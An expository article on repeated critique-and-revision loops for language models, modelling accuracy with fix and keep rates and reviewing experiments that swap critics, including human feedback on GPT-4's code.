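# How the Quality of AI Feedback Limits What a Model Gains from Repeated Critique

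## What iterated critique is and what its parts do

Iterated critique is a way of improving a language model's answers. A model writes an answer, the same model or another one writes comments on it, and a model revises the answer using the comments. The critique and revision steps then repeat on the new version. Developers use iterated critique in AI agents, which check intermediate results before acting on them, and to produce training data.

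The method often works, but the gains shrink quickly. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave strong models up to ten attempts at each problem, with feedback after every wrong one. Accuracy typically rose fast for two to four rounds and then much more slowly. Poor feedback may be part of the reason, since a model has little chance of repairing an error that the feedback never mentions, and bad advice can turn a right answer into a wrong one. It can't be the whole reason, because the feedback in this experiment came from a model with access to the correct answers, and accuracy still levelled off below what that feedback should have made possible. How much of the slowdown poor feedback explains is an open question.

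### The loop

The loop has three roles. The *generator* writes the first answer. The *critic* reads the task and the answer and writes a critique. The *reviser* reads the task, the answer and the critique, and writes a new answer. One critique plus one revision make a *round*. If $x$ is the task and $y_t$ the answer after $t$ rounds, then

$$y_{t+1} = R(x, y_t, C(x, y_t)),$$

where $C$ is the critic and $R$ the reviser. The critic affects the result only through the text it hands over, so an accurate critique that the reviser ignores is worth nothing. (Some versions also show the reviser all the earlier answers and critiques.) These are jobs rather than separate models. The generator and the reviser are often the same model, and in self-critique one model does all three.

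*Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* (Yang, Harris and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an example. The task is to plan a morning of meetings, starting from the Castro in San Francisco at 9:00. Ronald is in Chinatown from 9:30 to 11:30 and needs 75 minutes. Nancy is in Nob Hill from 11:15 to 12:00 and needs 30. The generator's schedule has two errors. It gives Ronald only 60 minutes, and it starts Nancy's meeting 25 minutes before she is available.

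Yang and colleagues gave this schedule to two critics from the Qwen3 family of open models. The small one, with 0.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), caught only Ronald's short meeting. The large one, with 32 billion, caught both errors. Their experiment stopped after one round, but we can continue the example by hand with a critic that finds one error at a time.

| | Ronald | Nancy | Errors left |
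|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 9:30–10:30 | 10:50–11:20 | 2 |
| After round 1 | 9:30–10:45 | 11:05–11:35 | 1 |
| After round 2 | 9:30–10:45 | 11:15–11:45 | 0 |

In round 1, the reviser lengthens Ronald's meeting by 15 minutes and moves Nancy's 15 minutes later to keep the travel time between them. Nancy's meeting still starts ten minutes too early. In round 2, the critic points this out, and the reviser moves her meeting to 11:15.

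This task comes from a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) that gives credit only for a schedule that meets every constraint. Round 1 was therefore useful but earned nothing, and the scores run 0, 0, 1. The large critic could have fixed the schedule in one round, so extra rounds can partly make up for a less thorough critic. But they help only if a later critique catches what an earlier one missed, and a critic that never checks availability windows will miss Nancy's problem in every round.

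### At test time and in training

At test time, when a model is answering someone's request, the loop changes only the answer. The model stays the same, so its next schedule will have the same kinds of errors. In training, developers use critiques to change the model's weights (its parameters), aiming to make its *first* answer better without a critic. The survey *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (2023) similarly separates training-time correction from "post-hoc" correction of finished answers, with a class in between for methods that intervene during generation.

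A model can learn to use critiques without getting better at first attempts. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. In each training exchange, the model made an attempt, received a critique from a much larger model, and tried again. The model learned to use the feedback, but on most tasks its first attempts ended up only about as good as they did under ordinary training without critiques. To improve first attempts further, Song and colleagues had to add training objectives that made the model imitate its own corrected answers or predict the critique. A flat training curve can therefore mean that the gains from critique did not transfer to first attempts, even if every critique was accurate.

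Both uses appeared within about a year. In April 2022, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues) had a version of GPT-3 revise its summaries according to human-written feedback, then trained GPT-3 on the revisions, using only 100 pieces of feedback. Two other papers that year used models as the critics. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues) trained models to critique and refine answers, and *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues) trained a model on responses that it had itself criticised and revised. The test-time loop with one model in all three roles followed in March 2023, in *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues).

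### What a critique contains, and how it goes wrong

A full critique of the schedule after round 1 might read: "This is wrong. Nancy's meeting starts at 11:05, but she is only free from 11:15. Move it to 11:15." The first sentence is the *verdict*, the judgement that the answer is right or wrong. The second is the *diagnosis*, which gives the location of the error and the reason it is an error. The third is the *repair suggestion*.

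Many critiques lack one or more of these parts. The simplest feedback that Jiang and colleagues tested was only a verdict that the answer was wrong. By contrast, the critic of computer code in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) wrote an analysis, suggestions for improvement and a final verdict. The loop stopped as soon as that verdict was "correct", so the verdict also served as the stop signal. If the critic misses an error, the loop ends with a wrong answer, and if it rejects a right answer, the reviser may spoil it.

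*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) reports cases of critics approving wrong solutions and rejecting correct ones in a pilot study with 100 olympiad mathematics problems. A weak critic, Llama-3.1-8B, approved a solution that gave 6 when the correct answer was 133. Its review restated the solution in polished language and checked nothing. In another case, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reviewed its own work, rejected a correct count of 17 circles with a confident argument about the nine-point circle of a triangle, and changed the answer to 7. Tanveer picked these cases for their clarity, so they illustrate how critiques fail but not how often.

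The diagnosis can be wrong even when the verdict is right. On a problem about placing bishops on a chessboard, the same Gemini model supported its criticism with an unjustified formula. The formula gives 42, but the correct answer is 38. A reviser that used it would end up with a wrong answer even if it had started with the right one. Such a critique is hard to recognize as wrong because it is specific, fluent and full of mathematics.

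Repair suggestions can be vague or harmful. "Check the times again" is sound but nearly useless advice for the meeting schedule. A critique is *actionable* when it is specific enough for the reviser to turn it into a definite change. Whether a critique is actionable depends partly on the reviser, as Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*. Correct feedback may be too abstract or too difficult for a given model to carry out, while feedback that is easy to follow may lead only to superficial edits. They therefore score separately whether the critique is valid, whether the reviser followed it, and whether the aspect it targeted improved.

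It also matters whether a critique leaves something out or gets something wrong. Yang and colleagues graded critiques by hand on a five-point scale. A 5 is correct and complete, a 4 is correct with omissions, and a 3 is imperfect but harmless. A 2 has at least one incorrect recommendation, and a 1 is fundamentally wrong. They call critiques with either of the two lowest grades *misleading*. The small critic's comment about Ronald was a 4. An omission like that can be made up for in a later round, but a misleading critique may introduce new errors that have to be found and corrected in later rounds.

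### Why the gains might stop

A *plateau* is a flattening of accuracy over rounds or training steps. The term refers only to the shape of the curve, which has at least three possible explanations.

The critic may have already pointed out every error it can detect. After that, it either approves the answer or raises false objections. If this is what limits improvement, a better critic should raise the plateau even with the same reviser.

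The reviser may also be unable to use the feedback it receives. In 2022, Scheurer and colleagues gave models an unambiguous instruction to delete up to three specified words from a sentence. The largest GPT-3 produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time, and the next size down did so 8.7% of the time. Current models can delete words easily, but a milder version of the problem persists on harder tasks. In *Precise but Uncoupled*, Chih-Hsuan Yang (2026) compared two ways of organising a team of models on competition mathematics. In one, a dedicated reviewer advised the model doing the work, and 86% of its warnings pointed to a real error. In the other, the models discussed a shared answer as a group, and 64% of warnings pointed to a real error. The team with the dedicated reviewer still had lower accuracy on the problems, and its correct critiques were much less likely to change the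 next answer.

Finally, the remaining problems may be too hard for both models. In that case, the early rounds fix the easy errors and leave problems that the critic cannot diagnose correctly and the reviser could not solve even with a correct diagnosis. Replacing only one of the models would then do little.

Looking at which answers change is not enough to tell these apart. In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) studied models that reviewed their own answers or debated with copies of themselves, in 14 combinations of model, benchmark and method. When a model changed an answer, the new one was wrong between 53% and 94% of the time. They counted every change as a detected error, including changes that may have been random variation. So accuracy can stay the same while models replace one wrong answer with another. But the experiments included no feedback known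 to be good, so a wrong replacement could come from a reviser that mishandled a sound objection or from a problem the model could not have solved anyway.

Jiang and colleagues got closer by using a critic that had the answer key. They sorted the problems still unsolved after ten attempts into *feedback resistance* (the model failed to incorporate clear and accurate feedback), *feedback quality* (the feedback was wrong, ambiguous or irrelevant) and a remainder for issues such as ambiguous questions and formatting. The first two categories match the reviser and critic explanations quite well. But no category covers problems that are too hard for both models, and a problem that was too hard for the reviser would probably be counted as resistance. That label can mislead, because it suggests that the model refused feedback it may have been unable to use.

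### Counting successes

The basic measure is *pass@1*, the share of problems that a model gets right when it has a single try at each. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of $k$ tries is right. The standard way of estimating it comes from Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. For each problem, one samples $n$ answers, counts the $c$ correct ones, and computes

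$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

averaged over problems. The fraction is the probability that $k$ answers picked from the $n$ are all wrong. With 3 correct answers out of 10, pass@1 is 30% and pass@5 is $1 - 21/252$, or about 92%. Putting 30% into the simpler formula $1-(1-p)^5$ gives 83%, and Chen and colleagues point out that this shortcut is consistently too low.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses that pass@k assumes the tries are independent draws from the model. Successive answers in a critique loop are not independent, since each one builds on the last. Pass@k is still a useful baseline for the loop, because it shows what the generator could reach by trying again without critique. But it is a generous baseline, since someone has to pick the right answer out of the $k$, and a user usually can't. The loop of Jiang and colleagues has a similar advantage. It uses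 the answer key to stop at the first correct answer, so its accuracy can never fall from one round to the next.

Accuracy can fall in a loop without an answer key, so it helps to count the answers *fixed* (wrong before revision, right after) and *spoiled* (right before, wrong after). Xie and colleagues report both as percentages of all problems in a set of hard programming problems. Two of their critics reached exactly the same accuracy with different percentages of fixed and spoiled answers.

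| Critic | Right before | Fixed | Spoiled | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The generator itself, untrained as a critic | 7.88 | 2.30 | 1.82 | 8.36 |
| The same model after training on example critiques | 7.88 | 3.52 | 3.03 | 8.36 |

Dividing each count by the number of answers it could have included turns it into a rate. The *fix rate* is the chance that a wrong answer becomes right in one round, and the *keep rate* is the chance that a right answer stays right. Training the critic raised the fix rate from 2.5% to 3.8% and lowered the keep rate from 77% to 62%, while accuracy stayed about the same.

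Both rates depend on the reviser as well as the critic. When Gemini reviewed its own solutions in Tanveer's pilot, it raised a false alarm on 18 of 52 correct answers. The reviser returned the same answer in 15 of those cases and changed the other 3, all of which became wrong. The keep rate was 94%, mostly because the reviser ignored the critic's false alarms.

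## A mathematical model of why repeated revision levels off

Suppose that a loop has the same fix rate and the same keep rate in every round. Together with the starting accuracy, these two numbers determine the whole accuracy curve, including the point where it flattens. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived this curve in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, for models that revise their own answers. They call the keep rate the "confidence level" and the fix rate the "critique score", following the same group's earlier paper *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024). (Despite its name, the critique score doesn't grade critiques.)

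### The recursion and its ceiling

Take 100 problems, of which the generator gets 40 right. With a keep rate of 90% and a fix rate of 30%, one round preserves 36 of the 40 right answers and fixes 18 of the 60 wrong ones, which makes 54. In general, if $A_t$ is the accuracy after $t$ rounds,

$$A_{t+1} = \text{keep}\times A_t + \text{fix}\times(1-A_t).$$

The second round gains less. The loop now has 54 right answers to spoil and only 46 wrong ones to fix, so it spoils 5.4, fixes 13.8 and gains 8.4, compared with 14 in the first round. The gains keep shrinking until the loop spoils as many answers as it fixes. That happens at 75 right answers, where it spoils 7.5 and fixes 7.5 in every round. This accuracy is the loop's *ceiling*, the level it approaches as rounds are added. Setting $A_{t+1}=A_t=A^*$ in the recursion gives the ceiling for any pair of rates:

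$$A^* = \frac{\text{fix}}{1-\text{keep}+\text{fix}}.$$

Subtracting $A^*$ from both sides of the recursion shows how fast the loop gets there. The distance to the ceiling shrinks by the same factor, $\text{keep}-\text{fix}$, in every round, so

$$A_t = A^* - (\text{keep}-\text{fix})^t\,(A^*-A_0).$$

In the example, the factor is 0.6, and accuracy rises from 40% to 54%, 62.4%, 67.4%, 70.5% and 72.3% over five rounds. Most of the gain comes from the first two rounds, even though the critic and the reviser are as good in round five as in round one. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, fitted exponential curves to repeated debugging by 18 models and concluded that most lose 60–80% of their debugging capability within two or three attempts. But constant rates also produce gains that shrink exponentially, so the shape of the curve alone is weak evidence that capability has fallen.

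Yang, Zhang and colleagues draw three corollaries. The first is that starting accuracy doesn't affect the ceiling. A better generator only raises the accuracy the loop starts from, and if that is above the ceiling, accuracy falls. With the same rates and 90 right answers at the start, the first round leaves 84. The second is that the loop settles faster when $\text{keep}-\text{fix}$ is small. Faster settling isn't always an improvement, since cutting the keep rate in the example from 90% to 70% also lowers the ceiling to 50%. The third is that the ceiling is 100% when the keep rate is exactly 100%.

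The danger for an accurate generator is easy to underestimate. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, writes the break-even condition for one round as

$$\text{fix} > \frac{A}{1-A}\,(1-\text{keep}).$$

For revision to raise accuracy, the fix rate has to be more than three times the spoiling rate when accuracy is 75%, and more than nineteen times when it is 95%. So if a loop starts at 95% and spoils more than one right answer in nineteen, accuracy falls even if it fixes every wrong answer. Reitich applies the same accounting to an older result in which one round of self-correction took GPT-4 from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 on grade-school mathematics. GPT-4 had only nine wrong answers to fix, so it must have spoiled between 8 and 17 right ones. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) derives the same relation and notes that it matters most for reasoning models,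 which already answer most questions correctly.

### The test by re-asking

For a single round, the recursion is true by definition. Extending it to later rounds assumes that the rates measured in one round still hold in the next. Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested this assumption on eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama3-8B, and eight datasets covering mathematics, code, instruction following and question answering, though they ran only some of the 64 combinations. In each round, the prompt repeated the question and the model revised its latest answer without an external critic.

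They estimated both rates from one round and used them to compute a curve, which closely matched the accuracy measured over five rounds. They also set Llama3-8B's starting accuracy artificially to values from 0% to 100% in steps of 20%, and it converged to the same value each time. When the prompt included "Are you sure?", the model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell towards a limit below its starting point. They attribute this to such prompts making a model give up right answers, which lowers the keep rate.

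This is good evidence that constant rates describe loops that re-ask the question. Yang, Zhang and colleagues left for future work the test of whether constant rates also describe a loop with a separate critic.

### The critic's share and the reviser's share

The two rates combine what the critic does with what the reviser does. A simple way to separate them uses four numbers:

- $d$, the share of wrong answers in which the critic detects an error
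- $r$, the share of detected errors that the reviser repairs
- $f$, the share of right answers on which the critic raises a false alarm
- $h$, the share of false alarms after which the reviser spoils the answer

If the reviser changes an answer only when the critic objects, the fix rate is $dr$, the keep rate is $1-fh$, and the ceiling becomes

$$A^* = \frac{dr}{dr+fh}.$$

The values $d=0.6$, $r=0.5$, $f=0.2$ and $h=0.5$ reproduce the example above. The table changes them one or two at a time.

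| Change | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 10% | 75% |
| Critic detects 90% of errors | 45% | 10% | 82% |
| Critic detects every error | 50% | 10% | 83% |
| Critic raises half as many false alarms | 30% | 5% | 86% |
| Critic detects 90% of errors but raises twice as many false alarms | 45% | 20% | 69% |
| Reviser repairs 75% of detected errors | 45% | 10% | 82% |

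Halving the false alarms helps more than detecting every error. The reason is clearer if the ceiling is written as odds:

$$\frac{A^*}{1-A^*} = \frac{d}{f}\times\frac{r}{h}.$$

Halving $f$ doubles the odds, while raising $d$ from 0.6 to its maximum of 1 multiplies them by only 1.67. A critic that objects to everything more often can lower the ceiling. *Confidence v.s. Critique* found that prompts that improved one of the two rates tended to worsen the other.

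The odds also show why accuracy curves can't reveal whether the critic or the reviser limits improvement more. All else equal, a critic that detects 90% of errors with a reviser that repairs 75% of those detected gives the same curve as a critic that detects 75% with a reviser that repairs 90%. Distinguishing the two cases requires recording the critic's verdicts or replacing one of the models.

In real loops, $r$ depends partly on the critic, because a repair is more likely after a good diagnosis. The assumption that nothing changes without an objection can also fail. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors but corrected only 26.8%, which fits the model with $r$ at about 33%. In the same study, a Claude model detected only 10% of its errors but corrected 29.1%, so at least some of its corrections must have come from answering again without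 having detected an error.

The reviser can also limit the harm from a critic's false alarms by ignoring them. In Tanveer's pilot study, Gemini ignored most of its own false alarms, so $h$ was only 17% even though $f$ was 35%. If it had acted on every objection, it could have spoiled up to 35% of the right answers.

### A check against a separate critic

Unlike re-asking, the code experiment by Xie and colleagues compares different critics. The generator and reviser were always Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model for programming, and the problems came from CodeContests, a benchmark of competitive programming. The experiment used three critics: Qwen2.5-Coder itself, GPT-4o, and a version of Qwen2.5-Coder that the researchers had trained with reinforcement learning to write useful critiques. Each loop started at 7.88% accuracy.

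Xie and colleagues had described revision with the same two rates. In a simulation they used a keep rate of 90% and a fix rate of 30% for "strong" critiquing, and 70% and 15% for "weak" critiquing, which correspond to ceilings of 75% and 33%. The fix rates they measured on CodeContests were far lower. With the trained critic, the first round fixed 4.73 points' worth of answers and spoiled 0.85, so the rates are

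$$\text{fix}=\frac{4.73}{92.12}=5.1\%, \qquad 1-\text{keep}=\frac{0.85}{7.88}=10.8\%,$$

and the ceiling is $5.1/(5.1+10.8)$, or about 32%. The same calculation for the other critics gives the following.

| Critic | Fix rate | Keep rate | Ceiling | Computed accuracy, round 5 | Observed accuracy, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 2.5% | 77% | 9.8% | 9.3% | 9.21% |
| GPT-4o | 5.3% | 74% | 16.8% | 15.4% | 12.48% |
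| Trained critic | 5.1% | 89% | 32.2% | 22.0% | 16.24% |

GPT-4o and the trained critic fixed almost the same share of wrong answers in the first round. The trained critic's ceiling is nearly twice as high because the loop spoiled fewer right answers. The formula also puts the three critics in the correct order. (The keep rates are rough, since fewer than 8% of the answers were right to begin with.)

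The mathematical model is much worse at forecasting accuracy. For the trained critic, its error is small after two rounds and grows from there. Xie and colleagues also report how many of the originally wrong answers were right at the end, and how many of the originally right ones were wrong, so we can see where the forecast fails.

| Rounds | Fixed, computed | Fixed, observed | Spoiled, computed | Spoiled, observed | Accuracy, computed | Accuracy, observed |
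|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.7 | 7.27 | 1.6 | 0.97 | 15.0 | 14.18 |
| 3 | 12.1 | 8.12 | 2.2 | 0.85 | 17.8 | 15.15 |
| 5 | 17.2 | 9.21 | 3.1 | 0.85 | 22.0 | 16.24 |

Both kinds of change nearly stopped. After the first round, the loop no longer turned originally right answers into wrong ones, and by round five it had corrected only about half as many wrong answers as it would have at constant rates.

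This casts doubt on the one forecast that looked accurate. When Qwen2.5-Coder is its own critic, constant rates imply that after five rounds it gains 6.9 points from fixed answers and loses 5.5 from spoiled ones, but the experiment found 3.76 and 2.42. Both predictions are about three points too high, and the errors cancel in the overall accuracy. A good match between accuracy curves is therefore a weaker test than it looks, and such matches are most of the evidence from the re-asking experiments. Yang, Zhang and colleagues checked the two rates directly for Llama3-8B and found them nearly constant, but that test also had no critic.

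### What the stop rule does

Part of the shortfall comes from the stop rule that Xie and colleagues used, which ends revision when the critic first approves an answer. In the recursion, a wrong answer has a new chance of repair in every round, but under this rule a wrong answer that the critic approves is not revised again.

The four numbers from the earlier example show the size of the effect. Let $u$ be the chance that an answer which is wrong now ends up right, and $v$ the same chance for an answer which is right now. In each round the critic approves 40% of wrong answers and 80% of right ones. If its judgements are independent from round to round, then

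$$u = 0.3v + 0.3u, \qquad v = 0.8 + 0.1v + 0.1u,$$

which gives $u=40\%$ and $v=93\%$. A loop that starts at 40% accuracy now ends at 61%, well short of the 75% it would reach without the stop rule. But a loop that starts at 90% ends at 88%, when it would otherwise sink to 75%. Stopping on approval protects a strong generator and holds back a weak one, and the ceiling no longer has the same value for every starting point.

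The CodeContests figures fit this pattern. The critic has presumably approved most of the answers that are still right after the first round, which would explain why revision stopped turning right answers into wrong ones so early. But revision also can't correct wrong answers that the critic has approved.

### What unequal difficulty does

The fix rate would fall even without a stop rule, because the problems that remain unsolved are harder. Yang, Zhang and colleagues begin their derivation with a single question, where constant rates are plausible because the model is given only its latest answer and nothing that indicates the round. They then average over all questions and treat the averages as constant too. But the average fix rate covers only the answers that are still wrong, and the easy problems leave that group first.

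In this example, 50 problems are easy, with a fix rate of 50%, and 50 are hard, with a fix rate of 2%. The keep rate is 90% for both groups. The generator starts with 60% of the easy problems right and 10% of the hard ones. In the first round the loop fixes 10.9 of the 65 wrong answers, so an experimenter who doesn't know about the two groups will measure a fix rate of 16.8%. The last column shows the forecast based on that rate.

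| Round | Easy problems right | Hard problems right | True accuracy | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 10.0% | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| 1 | 74.0% | 10.8% | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| 2 | 79.6% | 11.5% | 45.6% | 47.8% |
| 3 | 81.8% | 12.1% | 47.0% | 51.8% |
| 5 | 83.1% | 13.1% | 48.1% | 56.8% |
| Ceiling | 83.3% | 16.7% | 50.0% | 62.6% |

The forecast overstates the ceiling by almost 13 points. As with the trained critic, the error is small in round two and then grows. The measured fix rate drops from 16.8% to 12.8% in the second round and 11.0% in the third, although neither the critic nor the reviser has changed on any problem.

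Differences in difficulty this large occur in practice. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* followed GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 through ten attempts to repair their own programs. Failed programs were 36 times as likely to be repaired when the model had solved the same task in another first attempt as when every first attempt had failed. The kind of error also matters. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026), models often repaired syntax and runtime errors quickly, while errors in logic or in the choice of algorithm persisted.

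Reitich measured the error in forecasts that ignore such differences. On synthetic mathematics problems, one model revised its answers after seeing another model's worked solution, and a third model then checked and corrected them. Reitich estimated the rates for each step and combined them to forecast the final accuracy on new problems. With a single set of rates for all problems, the forecast was 12 points too high for systems of two equations and 11 points too high for the most deeply nested arithmetic. Separate rates for each type of problem cut these errors to 2 and 6 points. The remaining 6-point error suggests that problems varied in difficulty even within a type, or that the chance of success in the second step depended on more than whether the answer was right after the first.

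Results from long loops are also evidence against the claim that the starting point doesn't matter. Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite look for bugs in competition programs for up to 100 turns, without tests or a record of earlier versions. When it made one small edit at a time, the fix rate was 6.2% in runs that began with a correct program and 2.3% in runs that began with an incorrect one. Together with the rates of spoiling, these imply ceilings of about 17% and 8% for the same model on the same 20 problems. One likely reason is that the model often cycled between adding a change and removing it, so a program that was once correct could become correct again when the model undid its own damage. When the model rewrote the whole file each time, the fix rate was instead lower in runs that began with a correct program (4.0%)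 than in runs that began with an incorrect one (10.1%).

A low fix rate can come from the current answer as well as from the difficulty of the problem. Adnan and Kuhn cleared the conversation partway through and restarted from the problem statement, keeping the total at six attempts. Accuracy rose for most of the models, and for Llama 3.1 8B it rose from 72.6% to 82.3%. The models were therefore able to solve at least some of the problems with a low fix rate, but the attempt they were trying to repair held them back.

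The keep rate can also drift up or down. Models tend to lose their least stable right answers first, so the ones that remain are more stable and the keep rate rises. But *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) found that in open-ended generation, models changed right answers to wrong ones more often as the number of revisions grew. On multiple-choice questions, the same study found little drift, and models seldom overturned a wrong first answer.

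### When the critic raises no false alarms

If the loop never spoils a right answer, the keep rate is one and the solution simplifies to

$$A_t = 1-(1-\text{fix})^t\,(1-A_0).$$

The share of problems solved approaches 100% for any fix rate above zero. If the model solves 40% of problems at first and fixes 30% of the unsolved ones in each round, about 10% of problems remain unsolved after five rounds and fewer than 2% after ten.

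Yang, Zhang and colleagues simulated this case by treating a question as finished once the model answered it correctly, and they report that accuracy converged to 100%. This is unsurprising for multiple-choice questions, because a model assigns at least a small probability to every option. Knowing that an answer is wrong also narrows the choice. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) notes that a model that rules out its first answer to a four-option question and guesses among the others will be right a third of the time. If it kept ruling out options, it would answer every such question correctly by its fourth try.

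Open-ended problems have no such short list of answers, and the fix rate for some of them may be zero. In *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, the model produced the same wrong program ten times in about 38% of the cases that never recovered, and in about 49% when it could see its full history of attempts. This repetition is much stronger evidence that the model is stuck than ten failures alone, which would happen about one time in nine even with a fix rate of 20%.

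A group of such problems lowers the ceiling by exactly its share of the total. Suppose the keep rate in the two-group example is one and the fix rate for hard problems is zero. The 45 hard problems that start out wrong stay wrong, so accuracy can't exceed 55%. The first round still fixes 10 of the 65 wrong answers, or about 15%, and an experimenter who puts that rate into the formula will get a ceiling of 100%.

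Fix rates close to zero don't lower the ceiling, but they can put it out of practical reach. If the fix rates of the unsolved problems are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share still unsolved after $t$ rounds is

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^t\,dp = \frac{1}{t+1}.$$

That leaves 10% of problems unfixed after nine rounds and 1% after 99. If every problem had the average fix rate of 50%, nine rounds would leave 0.2%. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves a general version of this for repeated independent tries. The chance of failing on any one problem falls exponentially, but if enough problems have success rates near zero, the average failure rate across all problems falls only as a power of the number of tries.

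The answer-key loop of Jiang and colleagues is a real case with a keep rate of one, because it stops at the first correct answer. This rules out false alarms and spoiled answers, so its accuracy must have levelled off because the fix rate was low on the remaining problems. The formula can't show whether the feedback on those problems was poor or the reviser couldn't use it.

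## Experiments that change the critic and keep everything else fixed

An experiment that changes only the critic can show whether the critic or the reviser limits a loop's gains, which an accuracy curve can't. Researchers collect one set of first answers, have several critics comment on them, and pass every critique to the same reviser. In the formula $y_{t+1} = R(x, y_t, C(x, y_t))$, only the critic $C$ changes. If the revised answers differ between critics by more than chance would explain, the critiques must be the cause.

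A critic swap that makes no difference is harder to interpret, because the new critiques may have been no better than the old ones, or the reviser may have been unable to use the improvement. Distinguishing these explanations requires grading the critiques. Without those grades, the two most direct swap experiments seem to contradict each other. Better feedback raised the success rate of repairs by more than half in one experiment, while a critic with fifty times as many parameters made little difference in the other.

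### Stronger models as critics of code

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) tested Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. The models wrote Python programs for HumanEval, a set of short exercises, and for 300 problems from APPS, a harder set that ranges from introductory to competition problems. The researchers ran each program on the full set of tests for its problem. If it failed, a critic received the problem, the program and the error message, and wrote a short explanation of the failure. The model that had written the program then used the explanation to write a new program.

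In this setup, tests determine whether each program is correct. They flag every wrong program, and critics see only those, so the loop can't spoil correct answers. The critic only diagnoses the error and suggests a repair. In terms of the mathematical model, the experiment fixes $d$ at 1 and $f$ at 0, and measures how much $r$, the share of detected errors that the reviser repairs, rises with better feedback.

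Olausson and colleagues replaced a model's feedback on its own programs with feedback from a stronger model. On APPS, Code Llama received feedback from GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 received feedback from GPT-4. On HumanEval, they tested Code Llama with feedback from GPT-3.5 and, separately, from GPT-4. In every case, the weaker model solved more problems with the stronger critic than with its own feedback, whether it started from one program or 25. On HumanEval, Code Llama gained more from GPT-4's feedback than from GPT-3.5's.

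A stronger critic is also a stronger programmer, and its explanation of a bug can reveal part of the solution. Users may want that, but it means that swapping in a stronger critic doesn't test fault-finding alone. A user with access to GPT-4 could also ask it to write the program.

A loop should also do better than asking the generator for more programs. Olausson and colleagues tested this by comparing repair with the same number of independent tries. When GPT-4 wrote 10 programs and repaired each failure once, it produced up to 20 programs, and its pass rate on APPS was 1.05 times that of 20 independent tries. When it wrote 2 programs and made up to 10 attempts to repair each, for up to 22 programs, its pass rate was only 0.97 times that of independent tries. In the most favourable settings, GPT-4 gained 8% on APPS and Code Llama gained 10% on HumanEval. GPT-3.5 gained very little on APPS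 overall, but up to 34% on the competition problems.

So a model's feedback on its own program helped about as much as another try. Feedback from a stronger model helped more, and revising with it beat independent tries by the weaker model at every limit on the number of programs. Those limits don't count the text of the feedback, but the overall trends were the same when the researchers counted every token (the unit of text a model produces).

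### People as critics of GPT-4

GPT-4 was the strongest model in the study, so Olausson and colleagues turned to people for better feedback. For each of 40 failing programs written by GPT-4, they collected two pieces of feedback from a group of 16 programmers and two from GPT-4 itself. GPT-4 then attempted 25 repairs with each piece. The table gives the share of repairs that passed all the tests.

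| Difficulty | With GPT-4's feedback | With human feedback | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 42.6% | 62.2% | 1.5 |
| Interview | 19.3% | 45.7% | 2.4 |
| Competition | 3.7% | 14.7% | 4.0 |
| All | 33.3% | 52.6% | 1.6 |

The ratio grows with difficulty, which Olausson and colleagues take to mean that GPT-4's feedback falls further behind people's on harder problems. The evidence for this trend is thin because few of the programs were hard. For the three rates to average out to the overall figures, 28 of the 40 programs must have been introductory, with only six at each of the harder levels. Even with human feedback, 85% of the competition repairs failed, either because the participants missed the real fault or because GPT-4 couldn't carry out the fix.

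The researchers also read all 160 pieces of feedback and recorded what each one contained.

| | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously inaccurate | 32 of 80 | 7 of 80 |
| Suggests a small change | 54 of 80 | 42 of 80 |
| Suggests a small change, inaccurate feedback excluded | 28 of 48 | 38 of 73 |
| Suggests a large change | 18 of 80 | 23 of 80 |
| Suggests a large change, inaccurate feedback excluded | 13 of 48 | 21 of 73 |
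| Expresses uncertainty | 0 of 80 | 7 of 80 |

Olausson and colleagues credit the human advantage to greater accuracy, more suggestions of large changes (a different algorithm, for example, rather than a different condition on one line), and a willingness to admit doubt. The counts support accuracy much better than the other two explanations. Among accurate feedback, 27% of GPT-4's and 29% of people's suggested a large change, and people expressed doubt in only 7 of 80 cases. Copying code from the feedback can't explain the gap either, since only two of the human responses contained any code or pseudocode beyond single expressions.

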